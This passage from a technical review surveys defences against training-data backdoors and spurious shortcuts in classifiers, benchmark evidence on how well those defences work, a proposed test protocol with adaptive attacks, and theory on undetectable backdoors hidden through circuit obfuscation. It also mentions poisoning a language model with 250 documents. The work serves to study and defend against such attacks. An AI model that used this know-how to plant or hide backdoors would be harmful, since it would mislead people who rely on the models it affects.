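The text filter by He and colleagues needs no trained network, because it only counts how often each word occurs with each label. For a word that occurs in n training texts, the score for a label is

z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the label's share of all texts and p̂ is its share of the texts that contain the word.

Suppose half of all film reviews in a training set are negative, and an attacker has inserted the meaningless word "mb" into 1,000 reviews, all labelled negative. "mb" then scores 0.5/√(0.25/1,000) ≈ 31.6. The word "dull", which appears in 200 reviews, 85% of them negative, scores 9.9. If the attacker had used only 30 reviews, "mb" would score 5.5, less than "dull". A cut-off low enough to catch this rarer trigger would therefore also remove honest reviews that contain "dull".

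He et al. set the cut-off at 18 standard deviations from the mean score. They also score sentence structures, using the path from the top of a sentence's grammatical tree down to each word. With 20% of the training data poisoned, using both kinds of score reduced the success rate of attacks that insert words or sentences to about what it would be against a clean model. For a word inserted into film reviews, the success rate was 9.0% both after filtering and against a clean model.

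When the trigger was a sentence structure, the filter removed 93% of the poisoned texts on news topics, but the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time. Filtering may therefore fail to stop a large attack even if it misses only a small share of the poisoned texts. About 1,550 remained in this case, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 to plant a backdoor in a language model.

At a poisoning rate of 1%, scoring words alone cut the success rate of the sentence-structure trigger from 87.1% to 4.4% on a set of questions and answers, but only from 75.6% to 38.2% on film reviews. The double filter also discarded between 3.5% and 37.6% of the clean texts, although this hardly affected accuracy. A version of the spectral filter did much worse in the same tests, missing 51% to 81% of the poisoned texts, perhaps because they were too common to be outliers.

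### Why every filter needs an assumption

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained network more likely to predict "cat". The altered dataset is plausible because cats do sometimes wear hats in photographs. A filter given only the dataset would have to treat it the same way whether someone had pasted in the hats or the original photographs had included them.

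An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to predict "deer". These are natural backdoors like those Tao and colleagues found by trigger inversion.

The same problem arises with accidental shortcuts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that somebody might want to classify the bird pictures by habitat, which would make the background the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. The images and labels could be identical in both cases. An information bottleneck depends only on the images and labels, so it must give the same answer whichever feature the user wants.

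Defences can still be useful, but each one fails when its assumption is false. Spectral signatures assume that poisoned images lie apart from clean ones, and many trigger-inversion methods assume a small trigger. Some defences guarantee that no small attack will succeed, but they assume that the features needed for good accuracy appear in more examples than the attacker can alter. Many useful features in real datasets are rare, so these guarantees cover only a few poisoned examples unless the defender accepts lower accuracy.

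Khaddaj and colleagues choose to assume that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the dataset. To measure strength, they let g(k) be the average output of networks on examples that have the feature, when exactly k training examples have it too. The strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of one more such example. A rare breed of dog is a strong feature by this definition, because each new picture helps a lot, while grass is a weak one. The assumption is reasonable for a working backdoor: without poison the network ignores the trigger, and with enough poison it obeys it, so the output must rise steeply somewhere in between. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one.

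To apply this, they trained 100,000 small networks, in most tests each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and estimated how much each training image affects the network's output on every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforce one another, removed the 10% of images that appeared most often in such groups, and retrained. In eight attacks, some of which left the labels correct, accuracy on triggered images rose from 11–76% to 83–85%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

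In one of the eight, the assumption failed at first. With 5% of the data poisoned, even half the dataset held so many triggered images that adding one more made no difference, and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data solved the problem, but Khaddaj and colleagues knew which images were poisoned and could see that something had gone wrong. Most defenders also can't train 100,000 networks. On a clean dataset, the method would probably remove images of rare dog breeds.

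### Group labels for a known shortcut

If the defender knows the shortcut, group labels supply the missing information. Group DRO, the method that Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds, looks for the network weights θ that minimise

max over groups g of (average loss on group g).

Group DRO gives more weight during training to whichever group currently has the highest loss. This does nothing if the network can memorise every training image, because every group's loss is then close to zero. On CelebA, where only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both group DRO and ordinary training. Stopping training early raised it to 88.3% with group DRO but lowered it to 25.0% with ordinary training.

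All those images need a group label, which is expensive. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, need far fewer:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, with no group labels.
2. Discard its final layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take a small held-out set with equally many examples of each group, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water.
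4. Train a new final layer on that set.

They list these results for Waterbirds:

| Method | Where it uses group labels | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| JTT | Validation set, to choose settings | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary training on a balanced subset | Training and validation sets | 89.1% | not given |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 93.5% |
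| Last-layer retraining | Validation set, to choose settings and retrain | 92.9% | 94.2% |

The rarest group has 56 images, so a balanced subset with equal groups has only 224. A pretrained network fine-tuned on that subset did better than JTT did with all 4,795 images. On CelebA, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%.

Last-layer retraining works because an ordinary network learns to recognise the bird even when it relies mostly on the background to classify the image. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the ordinary network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. A network trained on data in which the background always matched the bird improved from 38.4% to 94%. These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which must have helped. In the test that pairs a digit with a photograph of a car or truck, information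 about the photograph was much harder to recover when the digit always matched the label.

Strong compression could make last-layer retraining less effective. If the background perfectly predicts the bird's class in the training data, an information bottleneck may keep features of the background and discard those of the bird, and a new final layer cannot use features that the representation has lost. Last-layer retraining is worth testing on networks trained with and without a bottleneck.

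### When nobody has labelled the shortcut

If the shortcut is unknown, the defender has to guess which training examples contradict it. Many methods look for examples that a network gets wrong early in training, which requires choosing when to look. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, waits until training has finished. By then, the network classifies typical examples by a shared rule and has memorised the exceptions individually, so its predictions on the exceptions are easier to change. Kumar applies one fixed disturbance to all the training images, treats those whose predicted class changes as likely exceptions, and retrains with more weight on them.

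On Waterbirds, rebalancing with guessed groups raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8% without group labels. The same rebalancing with true group labels reached 85.8%, so guessing the groups gave about four fifths of the improvement. The comparison with Kirichenko and colleagues' results is less direct because their ordinary network started at 74.9%.

Few methods avoid group labels at every stage. Kirichenko and colleagues found that virtually all methods in this field use them to choose settings, even if not to train the network. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) lists JTT and Learning from Failure among these methods. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) compares eight methods and counts only three as free of group labels, one of which is ordinary training. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend that defenders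 who have group labels for a validation set also use them for retraining.

Wrong labels cause another difficulty. The network also has to memorise a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird, so a method that looks for exceptions may give it more weight. Waterbirds contains some mislabelled images. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) proposes a harsher test in which up to 60% of the labels in the rare groups are wrong and the other groups are unchanged. At 60%, most of the examples that a method upweights in a rare group could train the network to give the wrong answer.

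### Clean examples for an unknown trigger

Group labels are little help against a trigger. To assign them, the defender would have to know which images carry the trigger, and could then delete those images. The training set also has no stamped dogs labelled "dog" for group DRO to give more weight to, so group DRO would only try to improve accuracy on the stamped dogs labelled "cat". If the network were slow to learn the trigger, group DRO would make it learn faster.

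A few clean images are easier to get, but some ways of retraining on them do not reliably remove a backdoor. Replacing only the classification head failed in the tests reported in Trap and Replace. Fine-tuning the whole network is unreliable because none of the clean images contains the trigger.

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, get more out of the same clean images by using them twice. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network, which becomes the teacher. The original network is the student, and trains on the clean images with the loss

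CE + β Σ ‖A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖‖.

CE is the cross-entropy. A_T and A_S are the attention maps of the teacher and student. Each map is the sum of the squared activations of all channels at each position in the image. The sum in the loss runs over three depths in the network. The student thus learns to respond to the same parts of the image as the teacher.

With clean data equal to 5% of the training set, the student's average attack success rate (ASR) over six attacks fell from 99.0% to 7.2%, and its accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.8%. Fine-tuning alone, which is how the teacher was made, left an average ASR of 37.4%. But Li and colleagues chose a different β for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do.

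*Adversarial unlearning* searches for the trigger and removes its effect in a single procedure. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, call their version I-BAU. It solves

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ),

where the xᵢ are clean images with correct labels yᵢ, L is the loss, and δ is a pattern of limited size. The inner step looks for the pattern that does most damage when added to all the images, and the outer step adjusts the network to classify them correctly anyway. Ordinary adversarial training computes a separate δ for each image, but a trigger has to work on all of them, so here they share one. The search raises the loss on the correct label instead of aiming at a target label, so the defender need not know the target, or even how many targets there are.

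Simply alternating the two steps gave erratic results. The most damaging pattern changes as the network changes, so I-BAU includes an estimate of this effect in each update (the "implicit hypergradient" of the title).

Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training data poisoned. With 5,000 clean images, it reduced seven single-target attacks from a success rate of at least 98% to between 3.4% and 18.3%, and accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points. For one of these attacks, they also varied the number of clean images:

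| Clean images | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.9% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 83.6% | 3.4% |
| 2,500 | 82.2% | 7.0% |
| 500 | 80.1% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 76.9% | 4.0% |

A hundred images were enough to disable the backdoor, but the network lost eight percentage points of accuracy. Neural attention distillation needs more care. In the same paper, it cut accuracy on the GTSRB traffic signs to below 50%. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to the method's flipping of images, which can change a sign's meaning.

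I-BAU assumes that the trigger is roughly a fixed pattern added to the image. WaNet violates this assumption because it warps the image instead. The I-BAU paper includes a case study of WaNet, but an attacker who knows the defence still has an obvious reason to prefer triggers that move pixels.

### Choosing by what the defender has

| The defender has | Against a shortcut | Against a trigger |
|---|---|---|
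| Group labels | Retrain the last layer on a small balanced set; use group DRO with early stopping if the whole training set has labels | Ignore the labels and choose from the rows below |
| A small clean set, no group labels | Label the set by group if the shortcut is known, and add exceptions if it has none | Use I-BAU on a finished model; use Trap and Replace when training from scratch with a few thousand clean images |
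| Neither | Look for fragile examples as Kumar does, and check by eye what they have in common | Filter the data, then train with a decoy branch or unlearn the images that the network fits suspiciously fast |

"Clean" data means something different for backdoors and shortcuts. A hundred ordinary photographs of gulls at sea contain no trigger, so they suit the backdoor defence I-BAU, but they would reinforce a shortcut that links gulls to water. To counter that shortcut, the defender needs photographs of gulls on land.

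Defenders with neither kind of data should consider collecting some before they try a cleverer training method. They should not draw it at random from the suspect dataset; taking a hundred new photographs is safer. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a random sample of a hundred images has a 63% chance of containing at least one poisoned image. Inspecting the sample would reveal a trigger such as a yellow square, but probably not a slight warping.

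## Judging whether a defence works

Most of the defences described so far did well in their designers' own tests. Abad and colleagues, who proposed no defence of their own, reviewed 183 papers and ran about 3,000 experiments on 16 published defences. Many of these defences did much worse than their designers had reported.

### What the papers test

A typical paper tests its defence on three datasets and one to three types of network, against one to five attacks. About 73% of the papers use MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% use ImageNet-1K, the full 1,000-class version of ImageNet. Most of the attacks have visible triggers and change the labels. About 58% of the papers consider an attacker who knows the defence (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences).

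Many papers also leave out basic figures. Only 48% of those at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences report clean accuracy. Without it, a low attack success rate (ASR) is weak evidence that a defence works, because a defence can reach 0% ASR by ruining the network's accuracy. About 5% of the papers report run time, and most do not discuss how the defence affects a network that nobody has attacked.

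### Results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K

Abad and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. The attacks were BadNets, Blend, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, whose trigger is a single perturbation calculated to fool a network on many images. Every defence ran with its default settings. These are some of the CIFAR-100 results, averaged over attacks and networks:

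| Defence | Clean accuracy, no attack | ASR at 0.5% poisoning | ASR at 1% | ASR at 5% | ASR at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBD | 44.1% | 30.4% | 46.0% | 13.2% | 37.8% |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 26.7% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.5% |
| Neural attention distillation | 68.3% | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 24.6% | 24.6% | 25.9% | 26.2% |
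| Spectral signatures | 69.1% | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% |
| MetaSift | 12.6% | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% |

In PDB, the defender plants their own backdoor to override the attacker's. MetaSift is meant to pick out a clean subset of the training data. Without any defence, clean accuracy averaged 79.9% when there was no attack, and the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 73.7% across all the attacks and networks. Most of the defences weakened the attacks, but none came close to removing them while keeping the classifier useful.

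The columns average over different sets of attacks, so differences between them don't reflect the poisoning rate alone. Narcissus is a clean-label attack and cannot poison more than 1% of CIFAR-100, so the averages at 5% and 20% leave it out. Its absence may be why CBD, PDB and neural attention distillation all did better at 5% than at 1%.

On ImageNet-1K, only MetaSift worked. It kept the attack success rate between 0.1% and 1.4%, with a clean accuracy of about 71%, roughly the same as without a defence. The other defences left the backdoor working, ruined the classifier or did not finish. Anti-Backdoor Learning, for example, had a clean accuracy of 69.7% when the training data was unpoisoned but at most 0.2% when it was poisoned.

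MetaSift is still not a general solution, since it left a nearly useless classifier on CIFAR-100. Its ImageNet-1K result also covers only BadNets, Blend and WaNet, because the other two attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time on that dataset even without a defence.

The attack success rate (ASR) becomes meaningless once accuracy has collapsed. Neural attention distillation had an ASR of 50% on ImageNet-1K with no poisoned data. Its clean accuracy was 0.1%, which is what a network would score if it gave every image the same label. Such a network has an ASR of 100% if that label is the target class and 0% otherwise, so the 50% probably reflects how often the label was the target class.

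Results also depended on the network and the attack. With Trap and Replace on CIFAR-100, the attack success rate (ASR) was about 7% for DenseNet-121 and about 51% for the vision transformer. A defence that clusters the training data by compatibility failed even against BadNets, an easy attack, which still had an ASR of 93.8%.

### CBD in independent tests

In its designers' tests, CBD had reported average ASRs below 2%. In Abad and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, its average ASRs were between 13.2% and 46.0%. Its clean accuracy on poisoned data was between 40.6% and 59.9%, compared with an average of 74.9% without a defence. On ImageNet-1K, its ASR ranged from 1.3% to 58.9%, and its clean accuracy was 30% to 33%.

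The tests differ in several ways that could explain the gap:

- CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K have many more classes than the original datasets.
- Narcissus and AdvDoor were not among the original attacks.
- The new averages cover four networks, including DenseNet-121, on which the designers had not reported results.
- The lowest poisoning rate, 0.5%, gives CBD's backdoored network only 250 triggered images to learn from, half as many as in the designers' hardest case.
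- The designers chose the number of training epochs for their own data, whereas the new tests kept the defaults.

No experiment has separated these causes. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that using default settings probably made several defences look worse than they could be. This caveat matters more for clean accuracy than for the ASR. A user who sees accuracy fall from 80% to 44% will know that something is wrong and can try other settings, but can't measure the ASR without the trigger.

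Zhu and colleagues also tested CBD, using ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 10%. CBD's average ASR was 34.7% on CIFAR-10 and 33.3% on CIFAR-100, close to the 30.5% that Hu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. Both groups were proposing rival defences, so they had less reason to make CBD perform well. But clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 64.0% in Zhu and colleagues' tests, so a collapse in accuracy cannot explain the high ASR there.

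The average does not show how much CBD's effectiveness depends on the attack. On CIFAR-100, CBD cut the ASR to 0.6% for BadNets and 15.9% for WaNet, but left it at 40.4% for Blend and 99.1% for SIG.

### Why one training run misleads

The CIFAR-10 test set has 9,000 images from outside the target class. If a defended classifier assigns 1.6% of them to the target class when they carry the trigger, the standard error is

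√(0.016 × 0.984 / 9,000) ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 0.3 points either way. This looks precise, but it only covers the choice of test images. If the experimenter trains the network again, with different starting weights and a different order of examples, the ASR may change far more.

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, trained undefended networks on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds. The attack success rates (ASR) of BadNets, Blend and BppAttack varied by less than half a percentage point, but WaNet's ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. If an experimenter trained once without a defence and got 99.8%, then trained once with a defence that does nothing and got 63.6%, the defence would seem to have blocked more than a third of the attacks.

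Defences can add further variation to test results. Abad and colleagues repeated one test ten times, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate (ASR) fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences tested.

If a defence fails in one training run out of five, an experimenter who does three runs has a 51% chance (0.8³) of seeing no failure. With ten runs, the chance falls to 11%. The experimenter should also report the result of each run, because an average attack success rate of 10% could mean a weak backdoor in every network or a fully working one in one network out of ten.

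### A test protocol

A useful test of a backdoor defence would include these steps, most of which Abad and colleagues recommend:

1. Train without the defence on the same poisoned data, to check that the attack works.
2. Train with the defence on clean data, to find out what it costs a user whom nobody has attacked.
3. Repeat both at several poisoning rates, including some below 1%.
4. Use several kinds of trigger, including a clean-label one and one designed to blend in with clean images inside the network.
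5. Use at least one convolutional network and one transformer, and at least one large dataset.
6. Train several times with different random seeds and report the spread.
7. Report accuracy for each class, and accuracy on triggered images measured against their true labels.
8. Report run time and memory, compared with ordinary training on the same hardware.
9. Design an attack against the defence itself.

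An attack's success rate (ASR) without a defence matters because a weak attack makes any defence look good. Tajalli and colleagues tested Adap-Patch, an attack designed to make poisoned images resemble clean ones inside the network. Without a defence, its ASR on CIFAR-100 was only 3.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. A higher poisoning rate does not always make the attack more successful. On CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch had an ASR of 92.2% at a poisoning rate of 0.3% but 30.1% at 5%.

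For the fourth step, choosing triggers that are hidden in different ways is better than simply using many triggers. Tajalli and colleagues compared ten attacks by how much they changed the image, how far they separated poisoned from clean representations, and how strongly they concentrated the backdoor in particular network channels. BppAttack, which slightly reduces the number of colours, left the smallest traces in the image. Adap-Patch left the smallest in the representations, and Grond, a clean-label attack, left the smallest in the channels.

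No attack did best in all three areas. Attacks that changed the image less tended to leave slightly larger traces in the channels (rank correlation −0.28). Grond was only about average in its worst area, so the later measurements do not support Abad and colleagues' description of it as stealthy in every respect. A defence that stops an invisible trigger may therefore have been tested on an attack that is easy to detect inside the network.

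The seventh step can reveal damage that doesn't show in overall accuracy. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) applied a repair method to a backdoored CIFAR-100 network. The ASR fell to 0.05% and overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 24 to 26 points in each of three repetitions. The test set has 100 images in each of 100 classes, so a loss of 25 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.25 points, which small gains in other classes can easily offset. With so few images per class, a change of a few points may be noise, but noise doesn't explain a loss of about 25 points in every repetition.

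Measuring accuracy against the true labels would catch overcorrection of the kind seen with Trapping and Removing. A network that passes this test may still contain remnants of the backdoor. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found that attackers can reactivate a backdoor in a repaired network, in one case using only queries to the model. This matters most if someone will fine-tune the repaired network later.

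Published run times need checking too. CBD's designers report that it adds at most 17% to training time, but Zhu and colleagues found that it took 2,159 seconds on CIFAR-10, about twice the 1,052 seconds for ordinary training. In tests by Abad and colleagues, PDB and two other defences did not finish within ten hours, which is probably why they have no ImageNet-1K scores. Some other runs failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

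The full protocol takes a lot of computing time. The successful experiments by Abad and colleagues took more than 170 days, even though they ran most combinations only once. They suggest that researchers maintain a public list of baseline results so that new papers don't have to repeat old experiments. A small team could start with ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, using three attacks and five seeds, and try ImageNet-1K only if the defence works in those tests.

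### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive test should target the assumption that the defence depends on. The experimenter should state what the attack is meant to achieve, then measure whether it achieved this in the network that the defender trained:

| What the defence relies on | Aim of the adaptive attack | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A decoy learns the trigger early | Keep the decoy from learning it | The decoy's own ASR during the defender's training |
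| Poisoned images lie apart from clean ones | Mix the two groups together | The distance between the groups in the defender's network |
| The backdoor uses neurons that are quiet on clean images | Make it share neurons with the ordinary task | How active the neurons that respond to the trigger are on clean images |
| The bottleneck penalty outweighs the benefit of the trigger | Make the trigger more useful or easier to encode | How well a second network can detect the trigger from Z |

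The last column matters because an adaptive attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. For example, the noise used against Trapping and Removing did not transfer to the defender's network.

An experimenter can test how a defence performs when its assumption fails by breaking the assumption directly, for instance by stopping a decoy's training before the decoy learns the trigger. No real attacker could do this, but it would show how much the defence depends on its decoy. If the attack success rate stays low, another part of the defence must be blocking the attack.

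A successful adaptive attack proves that a defence has a weakness, but a failed one proves much less, because a better attacker might succeed. Papers should therefore report how many versions of the attack the experimenters tried, whether they optimised it against several networks, and what they let the attacker know. Experimenters should also test simple attacks, since a defence can stop a sophisticated attack and still fail against BadNets.

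### Tests with several shortcuts

Most of this protocol also applies to accidental shortcuts, with worst-group accuracy in place of the attack success rate. But a dataset can contain several shortcuts, and a classifier that stops using one may rely more on another.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) tests for this with Waterbirds-2S, a version of Waterbirds with a second shortcut. The background agrees with the label in 95% of the training images, and a faint stock-photo watermark agrees with it in 90%. Averaged over five runs, ordinary training scored 98.9% on images like those in the training set but only 66.5% in the worst group. The other results came from training on images edited to change one or both shortcuts:

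| Shortcuts corrected | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.5% |
| Watermark only | 85.8% |
| Background only | 93.4% |
| Both | 98.2% |

Correcting only the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on the group used to test the watermark. A test that covered only the background would have missed this drop. Methods that use group labels reached at most 89.6% accuracy in the worst group.

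Having several shortcuts also makes the most useful examples, those in which every shortcut contradicts the label, rarer. If the background contradicts the label in 5% of images and the watermark independently does so in 10%, both do in only 0.5%, or about 24 images in a training set the size of Waterbirds. Each additional yes-or-no shortcut also doubles the number of groups, so the test set has to grow or the worst-group score will depend on only a few images.

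UrbanCars, another benchmark with two shortcuts, combines misleading backgrounds with misleading objects next to the car. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) uses it to compare ways of correcting a pretrained network. When both shortcuts pointed to the wrong class, a simple, uncorrected classifier on top of the network scored 38.7%, the best competing method 61.3%, and the paper's own method 81.2%. Methods that used a language model to name the shortcut did worse than the uncorrected classifier on all four of the paper's measures.

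A bias correction method can do harm if it is given the wrong groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tried different ways of dividing four datasets into groups and found that some gave worse results than ordinary training. Random groups were generally harmful. The paper suggests that people who do not know what causes a bias may be better off without a correction method. A fair test of such a method should therefore include a run with the wrong groups, to show what happens when a user misidentifies the shortcut.

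Testers should also vary how the shortcut relates to the label. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tests each classifier on three distributions, because a classifier that no longer uses the shortcut should do about equally well on all of them. In the setting with the largest gains, a penalty based on MINE, the mutual information estimator, improved on ordinary training by about 10%, as did a penalty on another measure of dependence combined with rebalancing the data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) adds a harder condition, with very little data and very strong spurious correlations. Many users face this condition, because a small dataset may contain almost no exceptions to the shortcut.

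### What a defender can guarantee in principle

Experiments can only cover attacks that somebody has thought of. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can beat every possible attacker, including one who rewrites the classifier directly instead of poisoning its data. They define a game for classifiers with two labels:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original classifier f from a known class of functions.
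2. Chance picks one input x* from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored classifier f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but may disagree with f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which.

The defender can read the classifier's full description and test it on random inputs, but doesn't have the other classifier for comparison. The trigger is a whole input rather than a pattern that the attacker can add to any image. The defender judges one input at a time, which is easier than judging a classifier on its own. Earlier work had shown how to build backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect by examining the classifier alone.

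The defender's chance of winning depends on how flexible the class of functions is, as measured by its *VC dimension* d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is 1 minus an amount proportional to dε, but never less than one half, which they could get by guessing. They can therefore win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

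The winning strategy is to learn the classifier again from small samples. The defender draws random inputs, labels them with the classifier they received, and uses these examples to predict the label of the suspicious input. If each sample is small enough, it will probably miss all the inputs on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the majority label differs from the classifier's output, the defender rejects the input.

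For example, suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The proof uses samples of about 1/(5ε) = 200,000 inputs. Each sample has at most a one-in-five chance of including an input on which the two classifiers differ. When it includes none, the prediction method is wrong at most d/200,000 = 0.5% of the time. With enough votes, the defender loses at most about 1.5% of games.

If ε is as large as 1/d, the attacker can take d inputs that the class can label in any way, make them all equally likely, and change the label of one. The other labels then give no information about whether the attacker changed that one. As in Manoj and Blum's theorem on memorisation capacity, the attacker can insert a backdoor because the class has flexibility that the ordinary task does not need.

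Christiano and colleagues describe the voting strategy as a kind of regularisation, because it replaces a strange function with a more normal one that agrees with it on most inputs. But the general version takes exponential time. They also prove results for defenders with limited computing time:

- If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists for it.
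- The reverse is false, since some classes have an efficient defence but no efficient learning algorithm.
- No efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable (polynomial) size, under two standard assumptions from cryptography.

The first assumption is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that a program can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent circuits it started from. If both hold, the attacker can build the changed answer for x* into the circuit and scramble the result. Even with the complete circuit, the defender cannot find the change in any reasonable time.

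Decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, have a very fast defence if all inputs are equally likely. The defender rejects any input that takes unusually many questions to classify. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input has at most a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of reaching a given endpoint 20 or more questions deep, so fewer than 0.1% of inputs reach endpoints that deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs many questions to single them out, and the defender can count these without relearning the tree. Christiano and colleagues call such defences *mechanistic* because they examine how the classifier computes its answer.

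These guarantees all assume that the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has fixed the original classifier. Without this assumption, the attacker could start with a classifier that already treats x* as an exception, and present a version without that exception as the backdoored one. An exception would then not be evidence of tampering. Khaddaj and colleagues' example of cats with hats raises the same difficulty for training data.

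Real attackers choose their triggers. A stop sign with a yellow square on it is not a random draw from ordinary photographs, so a sample of ordinary photographs gives little information about how the original classifier would have labelled it. The bound in the proof is also weak for large networks. If a network's VC dimension is ten million, the bound guarantees better than a coin toss only when the backdoor affects fewer than about one input in 300 million.

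Christiano and colleagues study the problem partly as an analogy for an AI system that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere, but they say the analogy fails because the trigger is random. They suggest studying versions of the game in which the defender knows more about how the classifier was made. In their scrambled-circuit example, a defender with the secret key used to build the circuit could easily detect the trigger. Similarly, someone who controls the training run may be able to detect a backdoor that nobody could feasibly find in the finished network.
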